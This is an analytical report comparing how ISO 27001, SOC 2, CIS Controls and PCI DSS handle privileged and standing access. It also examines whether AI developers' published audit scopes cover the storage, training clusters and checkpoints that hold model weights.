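None of the four frameworks forbids a company's own administrators from holding permanent access under their own names. PCI DSS comes closest, because it requires temporary access for shared accounts, for people who log in through service accounts and for outside firms that connect remotely. A company can ban permanent access to its model weights and have an auditor test the ban, but it can also pass an audit without such a ban.

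### The rules compared

| Framework | Privileged rights | Review interval | Temporary elevation | Multi-party authorisation | Service accounts | Binding or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Restrict and manage them | Set by the company's own policy | Guidance suggests considering it | No two-person rule; guidance suggests that different people request, approve and implement a right | Control 8.2 covers them, with no fixed interval | A company can exclude a control if it gives reasons; the guidance is advisory |
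| SOC 2 | Manage access by role or system design, considering least privilege | "Periodic", as the company decides | Not in CC6.1 to CC6.3 | No two-person rule; companies must consider segregation of duties | A point of focus includes them in periodic reviews | The criteria are binding in an examination; the points of focus are advisory |
| CIS Controls | Use dedicated administrator accounts; in IG3, document each role's rights | Quarterly for accounts; yearly for privileges, in IG3 | Not in Controls 5 and 6 | Not in Controls 5 and 6 | Quarterly, from IG2 | Voluntary |
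| PCI DSS | Give the least privileges the job needs, with approval | Every six months | Required for shared accounts, logins through service accounts and third parties' remote access; guidance suggests it for employees | Two people for encryption keys that staff handle in cleartext | At an interval the company sets through a risk analysis | Binding through contracts, where card data is at stake; the guidance is advisory |

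In both ISO 27001 and PCI DSS, the guidance covers how long an employee's privileged access should last, but the binding rule doesn't mention time. Some commercial guides blur this difference. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, says organisations "need to follow" all twelve points of guidance on control 8.2, including the one on time windows, although the standard presents them only as points to consider.

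ISMS.online's comparison with the 2013 edition shows that the advice on time windows was new in 2022, so the committee has moved towards temporary elevation without requiring it.

### Twelve engineers with permanent access

Suppose twelve engineers look after an AI company's weight storage, and each has permanent read access. A year has 8,760 hours, so together they have 12 × 8,760 = 105,120 account-hours of access a year. If each engineer instead elevated their access for four hours twice a month, the total would be 12 × 24 × 4 = 1,152 account-hours, or about 1.1% as much. For at least 7,608 hours of the year, or about 87% of it, none of the twelve could read the files.

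The risk of theft wouldn't necessarily fall by 99%, because an engineer who wanted to steal a model could wait for her own access window. At ten gigabits per second, she could copy a two-terabyte model nine times in four hours.

Suppose the company keeps the permanent access but documents why each engineer needs to read the files, and a director approves each engineer's access. All twelve have separate administrator accounts with multi-factor authentication. A manager reviews their rights every quarter and finds that they all still look after the storage.

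A company can meet ISO 27001 while keeping permanent administrator access if it follows its own access policy and the risk owner accepts the remaining risk. The guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 suggests limiting how long a connection to a high-risk application can last, but an engineer under that limit could log in again as soon as her connection ended.

For SOC 2, the company can present the approvals and quarterly reviews as its controls. Cloudaware's *CC6.3-4 Reviews Access Roles and Rules* reproduces the point of focus on reviews, which is to look for "unnecessary and inappropriate individuals" and inappropriate service accounts. The manager has decided that all twelve engineers are necessary and appropriate, so there is nothing to correct. If a point of focus doesn't suit the company, the AICPA allows management to customise it or consider other characteristics instead.

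The company can also satisfy the CIS safeguards on accounts and access, even in IG3, if it completes the yearly check of privileges. The engineers log in often enough that their accounts never become dormant. CIS says the account inventory should include start and stop dates but doesn't say how far apart they can be, so the company could enter the last day of an engineer's contract as the stop date. Netwrix, a security software firm, advises administrators to use their privileged accounts only when an administrative task requires it, but the twelve engineers can follow this advice and still have the right to read the weights all day.

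PCI DSS would apply if the company kept its weights on the same unsegmented network as its payment systems. The engineers' access would still comply, because it has documented approval and fits their jobs, and the company reviews it twice as often as the standard requires.

The company could fail for other reasons, for example if two of the engineers shared a password or a contractor's remote account stayed enabled between repairs. It could fix both problems without shortening any of the twelve engineers' access.

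### How long an unneeded right can last

Suppose one of the twelve moves to another team the day after a review, and nobody remembers to remove her access. The next review is then the company's main chance to catch the mistake, and the longest she can keep the right depends on the interval:

- With quarterly reviews up to 92 days apart, she keeps it for up to 91 days. This is the CIS interval for checking accounts.
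- With six-monthly reviews up to 184 days apart, as PCI DSS allows, she keeps it for up to 183 days.
- With yearly reviews, she keeps it for up to 364 days, or 365 if the period includes a leap day. This is the CIS interval for checking privileges in IG3.
- ISO 27001 and SOC 2 set no maximum, so the answer depends on the company's policy and on whether its auditor accepts the interval.

These figures assume that the review takes place on time, that somebody removes the right the same day, and that the company failed to change her access when she moved, as it should have. PCI DSS requires companies to end access immediately when somebody leaves, but this rule doesn't apply to somebody who changes teams. For transfers, the PCI Security Standards Council recommends checking that the person's access suits the new job. It also gives the example of direct managers reviewing their teams monthly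 and senior managers reviewing their groups quarterly, which would catch most of these mistakes much sooner.

More frequent reviews have little effect on the total, though. Over 183 days, the engineer who moved has 4,392 hours of access that she doesn't need. The other eleven have 48,312 hours between them, and reviewers confirm each time that they should keep their access. Daily reviews could cut her 4,392 hours to about 24 but would leave the 48,312 unchanged, because reviews only remove access that the company can no longer justify.

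A reviewer could go further by asking how much of the access each person uses. High Table's *How to Implement ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.2* suggests asking whether people are still in the role, still need the access, and have used it in the last 90 days. An engineer who repairs the storage twice a month would pass all three checks, but the logs might show that she used the access for only 96 of the 8,760 hours she had it that year. That would be a good reason to switch her to temporary elevation, but none of the four frameworks requires a reviewer to compare hours of use with hours of access.

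Temporary elevation would also limit the harm if nobody removed the engineer's access after her transfer. Her last period of administrator access would end within four hours, although she could still request another until somebody removed her from the list of people allowed to request it.

### Does "least privilege" already include a time limit?

A security specialist might object that the frameworks implicitly forbid permanent access because they call for least privilege. On this reading, an engineer who can still read model weights overnight, when she isn't working, has more access than she needs.

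The purpose of the rule supports this reading. The PCI Security Standards Council says that least privilege helps limit the damage if an unauthorised person gets into a user's account. Keeping the account's rights switched off most of the time limits the damage further. ISO/IEC 27002 bases the related principle of need-to-know on the information a person requires to perform their "tasks", and it recommends removing access when the person doesn't need it. UpGuard, a security company, recommends least privilege and just-in-time elevation together, and tells readers to enforce time limits "rather than standing access".

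The other reading is that people should have the least access their job requires. The engineer's job includes repairing the storage, so she needs to read the files for as long as she has the job. Least privilege then limits which files she can open and what she can do to them. In the Council's own example, a database administrator shouldn't have the same privileges as the administrator of the whole system. This fits the reading because the example concerns how much each person can do and doesn't mention for how long.

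The PCI DSS glossary comes closest to an official interpretation of least privilege. It defines the term as the minimum that someone needs for "the roles and responsibilities of the job function", and it doesn't mention time. This definition matters because PCI DSS is the only one of the four whose rules on administrators' access require least privilege outright. In SOC 2, it is something for companies to consider. In ISO 27001, the phrase appears only in the guidance, which explains it as forbidding everything that the rules don't expressly permit. An engineer's permanent access meets that test if a director has approved it under the company's rules. Safeguard 6.8 of the CIS Controls doesn't support the objection either, since it concerns the rights that each role needs.

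The wording of PCI DSS also suggests that it does not require temporary elevation for employees. The Council wrote a time limit on third parties' remote access into the requirement, but its guidance on least privilege describes temporary elevation for employees as something that companies may wish to consider. There would be little reason to offer it as an option if the least-privilege requirement already included it.

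ISO/IEC 27002 is a little more ambiguous. It suggests allocating privileged rights "as needed and on an event-by-event basis", which seems to mean a new grant for each repair. But it explains in brackets that this means giving rights only to competent people, based on the minimum requirement for their "functional roles". It lists expiry dates and time windows separately.

In one published SOC 2 report, an auditor accepted the job-based reading. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR runs its tests of AI models. METR says it reviews access and roles quarterly "to ensure least-privilege access". Its other controls for CC6.3 are a written access policy, checklists for removing leavers' access, and access based on people's jobs. Its controls for CC6.1 to CC6.3 include neither time-limited elevation nor approval by two people. The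 auditor, Insight Assurance, gave a clean opinion on the design of the controls as of 1 August 2025.

This is only one report, on an organisation of about 30 people, and METR may limit some access in ways that it doesn't list. But METR holds sensitive information, including the performance of unreleased models and sometimes the fact that they exist. METR also uses a commercial compliance platform, and its controls are worded generally enough to suit almost any company, so other companies' reports probably contain similar ones.

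The frameworks' wording fairly clearly supports the reading based on jobs, but a company that follows it can still make a poor security decision. For sensitive information of high value, ISO/IEC 27002 suggests considering "dynamic access management" where a company needs close control over who can read it and "during what period". These systems can limit access to a set time, record each use and raise an alert on attempted misuse. Model weights are a very good example of such information, but this suggestion is also guidance rather than a requirement.

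### What temporary elevation costs

Temporary elevation makes people wait. If twelve engineers each elevate twice a month and wait ten minutes for each approval, they make 288 requests and lose 48 hours a year in total. That is a small loss for a company with valuable model weights. The wait matters more when a service is down at 3 a.m. and the approver is asleep. The company could let the on-call engineer approve her own request and alert the security team immediately, but it would then rely on the security team to stop a theft after it had started.

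Approvers can also stop paying attention. A manager who handles all 288 requests will get more than one every working day, nearly all of them honest, and after approving two hundred honest requests in a row probably won't read the next one very carefully. Requiring each request to name an open fault would give the manager something to check, although a dishonest engineer could report a fault herself. Sharing the work among several managers would make it less tedious, but each would see fewer of an engineer's requests and might miss an unusual pattern.

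Shorter windows can make this worse. If most repairs took two to four hours and the company cut the window from four hours to two, engineers would need a second approval partway through most repairs. The number of requests could rise from 288 to 576, but the total active time would stay at 1,152 hours if engineers used both windows in full. Engineers who get tired of asking may also keep a copy of the files somewhere the time limit doesn't apply.

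The company also comes to depend on the system that grants access. If that system fails, the engineers may be unable to repair the storage, and the people who maintain the system may be locked out too. High Table therefore advises companies to keep an emergency account in case their multi-factor authentication fails, monitor it, and store its password in a physical or digital vault. UpGuard calls for multi-factor authentication on every privileged account, including emergency ones. A company could probably satisfy both by protecting the emergency account with a hardware key that works without the main login system.

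An emergency account like this is also standing access. If it can read the weights at any time, it adds 8,760 account-hours a year, more than seven times the total for all twelve engineers under temporary elevation. The company can reduce the risk by locking the password and the hardware key in separate safes, so that two people have to open them, and by sending an alert whenever somebody logs in.

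The company also needs to monitor the administrators of the elevation system. Someone who can change the system's settings may be able to approve their own requests or extend a four-hour window to a year. If three people have that power permanently, they can still give themselves access to the weights at any hour, even though none of them is on the list of twelve.

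## Whether model weights fall within what AI companies have had audited

A company could limit every administrator of a system that stores model weights to four-hour access windows, pass its audit, and still keep another copy of the weights on a system outside the audit's scope. AI companies mostly describe their audit scopes by naming the products that customers buy, so auditors have probably examined some of the servers that run released models. It is much less clear whether they have examined the systems where companies train their next models.

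### What the companies have published

OpenAI gives the most detail. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix dated 28 July, lists eight enterprise products. Six are in scope for a Type 2 SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 and its privacy extension, ISO 27701. They are ChatGPT Enterprise, the versions of ChatGPT for education, healthcare and teachers, the coding assistant Codex, and the API Platform, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are in scope for only two of the three. The matrix doesn't include the free and personal versions of ChatGPT.

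OpenAI defines a product as in scope when "it is covered by the controls assessed under that framework". That is enough for customers who want to know whether an auditor has examined the service that holds their company's files. It is less useful for finding out whether model weights were covered, because weights are files on particular machines and the matrix doesn't list machines.

OpenAI's pages also differ slightly on the scope of its ISO 27001 certification. *Security & privacy* lists the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, but not Codex or the ChatGPT versions for healthcare and teachers. Perhaps OpenAI widened the scope and updated only one page. The certificate should settle the question, and it is publicly available on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*.

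OpenAI's SOC 2 report is available only to customers and others with an account. The latest report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and the previous one covered the six months before that, so together they cover 18 months without a gap. They can't contain evidence about access to any model that OpenAI has trained after June 2026.

OpenAI's PCI DSS compliance is much narrower. It covers the components of ChatGPT that support "delegated payment processing", which handle payment information when somebody buys from a merchant through ChatGPT. These components have no obvious need to store weights.

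Anthropic lists ISO 27001, ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI) and both types of SOC 2 report on a help page. An opening statement limits the page to commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, and directs users of consumer plans elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't give a separate scope for each credential. Auditors probably examined the commercial products, but the statement limits only the page, and the credentials could cover more. A model still in training isn't yet a commercial product, so the page doesn't establish that its weights are in scope.

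Google and Microsoft publish long lists of audited cloud services. In August 2025, Google Cloud (2025) listed generative AI on Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI systems, as in scope for ISO 27001 and SOC reports but not for PCI DSS. An older list (Google Cloud, 2024) also included AI Platform Training and Prediction. Customers use such services to train their own models, so the list doesn't show whether auditors examined the clusters where Google trains Gemini. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 overview* lists four families of services, including Azure and Microsoft 365.

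Google and Microsoft also hold ISO 42001 certificates. Google's covers its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Microsoft has one that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. In July 2025, Microsoft announced another certificate for the AI models it offers through Azure.

Meta is the best example of a company whose ISO 27001 certification covers particular services and may not extend to its model weights. Meta's *Data Privacy & Security* (2026) reports ISO 27001 and SOC 2 for the Cloud API, which businesses use to send WhatsApp messages, and warns that different terms could apply to optional AI services. Meta also obtained both for a service that managed companies' virtual-reality headsets, but stopped selling that service in February 2026. For access to its Llama models, Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments*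 cites an internal security management system and, for card payments, PCI DSS, but no ISO certificate or SOC 2 report. Meta has released the weights of Llama models publicly, so nobody needs administrator rights to copy those. But someone who saw only that Meta had ISO 27001 and SOC 2 could easily assume that they also covered any models it has not released.

SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok, describes itself as "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" on its *Security* page and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its trust centre. The French developer Mistral lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001. Neither company states the audit scope on these pages.

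The table covers these seven American and European developers.

| Developer | Framework | Stated scope | Date of page |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 | Six products in scope for both, including ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API Platform | 28 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | ISO 42001 | Consumer and business AI products and models | Undated |
| OpenAI | PCI DSS | Parts of ChatGPT that support delegated payments | Undated |
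| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types 1 and 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | None for each credential; the page concerns commercial products | Undated |
| Google Cloud | SOC reports, ISO 27001 | Many cloud services, including generative AI on Vertex AI | 13 August 2025 |
| Google Cloud | ISO 42001 | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | Undated |
| Microsoft | ISO 27001 | Azure, Dynamics 365, Microsoft 365 and Power Platform | Undated |
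| Microsoft | ISO 42001 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Undated |
| Microsoft | ISO 42001 | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI's, and Security Copilot | July 2025 |
| Meta | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 | WhatsApp Cloud API | 16 June 2026 |
| Meta | PCI DSS | Payment card data, including for the Llama API | Undated |
| SpaceXSI | SOC 2 Type 2 | None stated | 10 October 2026 |
| Mistral | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 | None stated | Undated |

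None of these pages cites the CIS Controls, perhaps because following them earns no certificate.

Some companies also display a badge from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that keeps a public register of cloud providers' security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) contains a questionnaire that OpenAI answered itself. OpenAI's badge is labeled "Self-Assessment", though OpenAI writes that the register "evaluated" its business products. Grok's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) is the same kind of questionnaire.

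### Products, production and research

The companies' pages name products. To assess a product, auditors mostly need to examine the production environment, which is the set of live systems that deliver the product to customers. But a company's newest model usually spends its first months in the research environment, where staff train, test and modify models.

Suppose the engineer's employer trains a model for 90 days. Every six hours it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy the work. If the company keeps one in ten of the 360 checkpoints, it has 36, and the last few are probably almost as good as the finished model. It puts the finished weights in the storage that the engineer manages, and researchers copy them to a separate cluster for testing. The company now has 38 copies, and it makes more when it releases the model and loads the weights onto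 production servers.

An audit scoped to the product probably includes the copies of the weights on the production servers, since the product can't work without them. This counts in the companies' favour, because a thief who reached those servers could take the complete model. But the auditors may have examined the servers because they process customers' prompts, and never asked who could read the weight files. The engineer's storage could be inside or outside the scope, because production servers load models from it but it also holds models that no customer can use yet. The checkpoints and the researchers' test copy are more likely to be outside.

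This affects which people the auditors check. If forty employees can copy some version of the weights, perhaps eight work on production and thirty-two only on research systems. An auditor who asks for a list of production administrators gets eight names and could find all eight properly approved without checking the other thirty-two.

METR's published SOC 2 report shows which systems its audit covered. The scope includes the live testing platform, its data stores, the tools that deploy new code to it, and the systems for alerts and for storing passwords and keys. METR excluded developers' sandboxes (separate areas for trying things out), accounts outside production, and anything that supports the service only "indirectly".

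METR doesn't sell a model of its own, but a developer could use the same wording. A training cluster arguably supports a chatbot directly, because it produced the chatbot's model. But the chatbot would keep working if the cluster were destroyed, so an accountant could reasonably call the support indirect. If the description also excluded everything outside production, there would be little room to argue that the cluster was in scope.

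Companies can write a wider scope. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), an ISO 27001 certificate for Microsoft that expired in June 2026, covered Azure and other online services "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". Its 21 pages listed individual services and sites, and showed that OpenAI's models on Azure were in scope in the public cloud but not in the separate cloud for governments. The word "development" may bring in the engineers who build a service as well as those who run it. But the scope applied only to services deployed in those clouds, so a model that Microsoft was training and hadn't yet offered to anyone could have been outside it.

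Microsoft's Azure servers need the weights of the OpenAI models they run, so some Microsoft administrators may be able to copy those weights. OpenAI's product matrix doesn't cover Azure's version of the service. A regulator who wants to know who can copy one company's weights may therefore need the scope documents of every company that hosts them.

None of this shows that any developer has left its research systems out of its audits. A company could include its training clusters under a product's name because they are used to make the product. Readers can rarely tell from public pages whether an audit covered research systems, but the scope statement on the ISO 27001 certificate and the system description in the SOC 2 report should at least narrow the possibilities.

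### What ISO 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI responsibly. An independent body can certify the system, and Anthropic (2025) reported that the audit firm Schellman had certified Anthropic's. According to the assessment firm Coalfire, the standard has the same clause numbers as ISO's other management standards, which makes it easier for a company to combine with ISO 27001. It leaves the details to the company and, in Google Cloud's words, "does not mandate specific AI controls". Auditors look at areas such as governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and suppliers, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. A company can satisfy auditors in all these areas without limiting how many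 administrators can read a model's weights or for how long.

Microsoft 365 Copilot passed its 2026 recertification with no nonconformities and no suggested improvements. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, reports that in the year before, Microsoft had moved Copilot from relying mainly on one family of OpenAI models to using several. The result is some evidence that Microsoft kept up its oversight while the product changed, but it is not evidence about standing access.

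OpenAI's ISO 42001 system is the only item in the table whose stated scope covers a developer's "models" in general. The scope includes OpenAI's role as an AI producer (an organisation that develops AI) as well as a provider, so the system may well extend into research.

OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate, even combined with ISO 42001, doesn't show that auditors have checked administrator access to all its models. ISO 27001 has the control on privileged access, but OpenAI gives the certificate's scope as a list of products. ISO 42001 covers the models but doesn't require any particular rule for their administrators. A company could close this gap by adding a rule to its AI management system that administrators get elevated access to weights only temporarily.

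### Controls that reach past the scope

The companies' best reply is that they rarely run separate systems for products and research. A developer may have one login system for all its staff, one access policy and one process for people who leave. If an auditor finds that the login system blocks departing employees on their last day, the finding also holds for a research cluster that uses the same system, whether or not the scope mentions research. Some controls also apply to people wherever they work, so a report on one product can contain evidence about staff who never work on it. METR's report, for example, lists background checks for new employees and confidentiality agreements for everyone who joins.

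This argument works well for who can log in but less well for what they can do afterwards, because a company usually grants permission to read a set of files separately, on the storage or through a group attached to it. An auditor who has checked the production groups has learned very little about who belongs to the research groups. Similarly, a company-wide policy may require a manager to approve every privileged right, but the auditor only tests whether managers followed it on the systems in scope. The research teams might follow the policy just as carefully, or they might have an exception because approvals slowed their experiments.

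Companies also have good reasons to keep their environments separate. In a document on its security measures, OpenAI commits to separating its testing and production systems and to restricting access to data by role. Separation protects customers, because someone who breaks into a test system can't easily reach their data. But the more completely a company separates two environments, the less an audit of one can show about the other, and the less reason outsiders have to assume that the same controls apply in both.

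Systems outside an audit aren't necessarily badly protected. A developer may well guard its unreleased weights more closely than anything in production, and Anthropic adopted its two-party controls on weights under its own safety policy, not because a certificate required them. Customers mostly care about their own data, so they have little reason to pay for an inspection of training clusters. Limiting an audit to the product is therefore sensible for a company selling one, but such an audit doesn't cover unreleased weights, so a company asked about them should offer some other evidence.

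### Questions to ask about scope

"Are your model weights in scope?" is a poor question, because a company can truthfully answer yes if a single copy is. Customers can often get the full SOC 2 report after signing a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator may be able to demand it along with the ISO 27001 certificate and Statement of Applicability. Neither the scope statement nor the system description has to mention weights at all, so some of these questions need a written answer from the company:

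1. What is the exact wording of the scope on the current ISO 27001 certificate, which sites and teams does it include, and which version of the Statement of Applicability does it cite?
2. Does the SOC 2 system description include the servers that load model weights and the storage they load them from? Did the auditor test access to the weight files themselves, or only to customers' data on the same machines?
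3. Which of these are outside the scope of each audit: training clusters, checkpoints, backups, test copies and finished models that the company hasn't released?
4. At what point does a new model come into scope: when training starts, when it ends, or on the day of release?
5. Which cloud hosts, business partners and outside testers hold a full copy of any model's weights, and which audit covers their administrators?
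6. Do research and production use the same login system and the same system for granting temporary access? Were the administrators of those systems in scope?
7. What period did the latest SOC 2 report cover, and has the company moved any weights to a system outside the scope since then?
8. On a stated date, how many human and service accounts could copy a full set of weights from any system, or give themselves the right to? How many of those accounts were on the lists from which the auditor drew a sample?

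## What auditors check and what they can miss

Even if the company answers every question about scope well and the engineer's storage falls inside the audit, the auditor still has to find out who can read the files. Most of the usual tests compare a company's records with its own rules, so they are good at finding access that nobody approved but much worse at finding approved access that lasts far longer than the work requires.

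### Testing one access review

PCI DSS makes this easy to follow because the PCI Security Standards Council publishes the assessor's tests beside each requirement. Requirement 7.2.4, for example, calls for a review of user accounts every six months. It would apply to the engineer's storage if that storage shared a network with the payment systems.

Requirement 7.2.4 has two tests. In the first, the assessor reads the company's policies and checks that they describe a review with all the required parts. In the second, the assessor interviews the people responsible and examines the documented results of past reviews. The Council's three testing methods are examining evidence, observing something as it happens and interviewing people. Neither test uses observation, so an assessor can complete both without watching anyone log in.

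A careful assessor starts with the list of accounts, because every later step depends on it. If the company types up the list itself, it can leave accounts out, by accident or on purpose. The assessor can instead watch an administrator export the list from the system, check that no filter hides any accounts, and compare the total with the number the system displays. To find missing accounts by sampling, the assessor has to pick accounts from another source, such as the storage system's own logs, and look for them on the list. Picking names from the list and looking for them in the system only checks for invented accounts.

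Under Requirement 7.2.3, the assessor then checks that each privilege has a documented approval, that the approver had the authority to give it, and that the privilege matches the person's role. To test removals, the assessor identifies people who have left, using a source such as personnel records, and checks that none of them still appears on the access lists. A list of people who changed teams would be just as useful, since the engineer's former colleague kept his rights when he changed teams.

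The assessor next examines the records of the reviews, checking the dates, confirming that the reviewers worked from the full list, and looking for evidence that the company removed any access they rejected and that management acknowledged the rest. If a manager opened a list of 400 accounts at 4:50 p.m. and approved all of it by 5 p.m., they spent an average of a second and a half on each account. Even if the paperwork looked perfect, an assessor might reasonably doubt that this was a review.

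Interviews can reveal practices that no document records, such as engineers sharing a login when the approval system is slow. They work less well when people have something to hide, or when the assessor accepts their answers without checking them. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that assessors in hurried SOC 2 examinations may take the client's word in areas that need more thorough testing.

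The engineer passes every step. If the assessor interviews her, she can truthfully explain that she needs to read the files to repair the storage.

### Why 25 out of 400 can look clean

Auditors often check a sample instead of every case. The PCI Security Standards Council doesn't set a sample size. The assessor has to choose one using professional judgement, document the reasons, and draw the sample from the complete population without the company's influence. The sample can be smaller if the company handles every case through one standard process, but it has to be larger if that process turns out not to work. A single case may be enough if the assessor has confirmed that software applies the rule automatically and correctly.

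Suppose the company granted access 400 times during the year, including 20 times without the approval its own rule requires, and the assessor picks 25 of those grants at random. The chance that the first has an approval is 380 in 400. If it does, the chance for the second is 379 in 399, and so on down to 356 in 376 for the last. Multiplying the 25 fractions gives about 0.27, so the assessor has about a 27% chance of finding no unapproved grants.

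Increasing the sample to 55 grants lowers the chance of missing all 20 to just below 5%. If 44 of the 400 grants lacked approval, a sample of 25 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. A sample with no unapproved grants therefore makes widespread failure unlikely, but it doesn't rule out dozens of unapproved grants among the 400.

Sampling is often good enough for a company that wants to know whether its approval process works. It is poorly suited to protecting model weights, because a thief needs only one account. If one of 400 grants lacked approval, a sample of 25 would miss it 94% of the time. The assessor would have to check 380 grants to have a 95% chance of finding it.

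A random sample can also miss every grant of access to the weights. If twelve of the 400 grants were for weight storage, there is about a 46% chance that the sample of 25 would include none of them. The assessor can avoid this by treating those twelve as a separate group and checking them all. The PCI Security Standards Council allows assessors to sample administrators separately from other employees, and tells them to include every type of process the company uses. Better still, software can compare all 400 grants with their approvals in a few seconds, which removes the sampling problem as long as the list of grants is complete.

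But checking more grants, or even all of them, wouldn't flag the engineer's permanent access. Auditors look for deviations, cases where the company didn't follow its rule, and permanent access approved by a director isn't one. An assessor could check all 400 grants, find that twelve people can read the weights at any hour, and correctly report no deviations. The result would change only if the company changed the rule or the assessor asked a different question.

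### How good are the audits in practice?

The best experiments on this are several years old and concern payment cards. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built a mock online shop called BuggyCart, with 35 security flaws they could switch on and off. They tested it with six commercial PCI scanners, which are automated services that check a merchant's website for weaknesses from the outside. None of the six fully followed the rules for such scans, and they certified versions of the shop that still had major flaws.

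The researchers also wrote a lightweight scanner, ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have made them non-compliant. The BuggyCart result is stronger evidence about auditors, because the researchers knew exactly which flaws were there, whereas the scan covered online shops in general and not a group that had recently passed an assessment.

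*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined three American standards, covering tax information, card payments and the electric grid, to find what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed every rule. It identified 148 problems of varying severity. Experts at organisations that use the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed that 36 existed in their own workplaces, and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. Permanent access to model weights is the same sort of problem, because a company can allow it and still comply fully.

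Both studies are now mostly historical evidence about PCI DSS, because they predate version 4.0, which the Council published in 2022, and Requirement 7.2.4, which became compulsory only in 2025. External scans of a website also reveal very little about which employees can read its files. The studies remain useful because they distinguish two ways an audit can mislead. The auditor can miss a violation, as the scanners did, or the rule itself can leave a gap.

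American accounting firms that do SOC 2 work have another accountant review them every three years, in a process called peer review. The AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025) covers about 19,600 peer reviews from 2022 to 2024. Among the reviews of firms' quality systems, 82% ended in a pass, 12% in a pass with deficiencies and 6% in a fail. In 2024, reviewers found that 12% of the individual engagements they examined were "nonconforming", meaning the firm hadn't followed professional standards in some important respect. For audits alone, the figure was 18%, down from 23% two years earlier.

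By the profession's own count, roughly one engagement in eight had a serious fault, so an accountant's signature does not guarantee that the work was sound. The count covers financial audits and other work as well as SOC 2, and the rate for SOC 2 alone could be higher or lower.

In May 2026, the AICPA warned peer reviewers about firms that have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across their SOC 2 engagements, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Such work is nonconforming because the accountant should design the tests around each client's risks. Reviewers who suspect copying may now select several engagements, often about five, and compare them with each other and with those from earlier years. In a copied examination, an auditor might test an AI company's password rules as thoroughly as a payroll firm's but never ask where the company keeps its models.

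Comparing five of a firm's reports is quite a good way to detect a reused template, even if the firm signs thousands. If every report comes from the same template, almost any five will show it. The comparison is much less likely to catch a firm that does honest work for most clients but skips the difficult parts for one.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, these worries became a public dispute over Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software. Delve offered to use AI agents to collect evidence and write reports in days instead of the usual weeks or months. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, one of Delve's founders said in January that the company had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries.

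In *Delve*, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of faking compliance. According to The Tech's summary of the posts in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), DeepDelver was a former client who alleged that Delve had generated fake compliance reports, skipped major requirements, and relied on supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways".

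The founders deny the allegations. In a video on 3 April, they called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. According to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*, Delve also said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards from its network and offering active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. It said its templates for documents such as board meeting notes were only starting points. One founder apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown too fast and "fell short of our own standard".

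The Tech reported the accusations and the denial without establishing which was right, and the apology is not an admission of fraud. The case still shows a weakness in any audit that depends on documents. If software can produce a convincing record of an access review, an auditor who reads only the record can't tell whether a manager looked at the list. To find out, the auditor needs to check the real system, for example by finding an account that the reviewer rejected and confirming that it no longer works.

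Automated evidence collection can also improve audits. The Journal of Accountancy notes that accountants can connect automated tools to a client's systems and pull data directly, instead of asking for dozens of screenshots. A tool that reads the storage permissions daily would give an auditor far better evidence about the engineer's access than two signed reviews a year.

### Who pays, who reads and who understands

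The company under audit normally chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for asking awkward questions may lose clients to one who isn't. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that mid-sized firms face "intense fee pressures". Software vendors add to the pressure by promising clients results in weeks or even hours before sending them to accounting firms. Linton and the other critics work for established firms that lose business to cheaper rivals, so they have an interest in this argument too. But the AICPA's instructions to peer reviewers suggest the concern isn't only about competition.

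According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements*, a contract with a vendor can threaten an accountant's independence if it limits the accountant's ability to set the scope and timing of the work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. For access to weights, the limit on evidence matters most, because an accountant who can see only what the vendor's software collects can't find a storage system that nobody connected to that software.

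The profession argues in its defence that auditors have a lot to lose. Accreditation bodies check many of the firms that issue ISO certificates, and companies that assess PCI DSS compliance sign an agreement with the Council to follow its qualification rules. Accountants face peer review, and a state board can discipline those who ignore the standards. Linton adds that an accountant can be liable for false claims that a third party makes on the accountant's behalf. These checks and penalties deter careless or dishonest work, and a large firm probably wouldn't risk its reputation for one client's fee.

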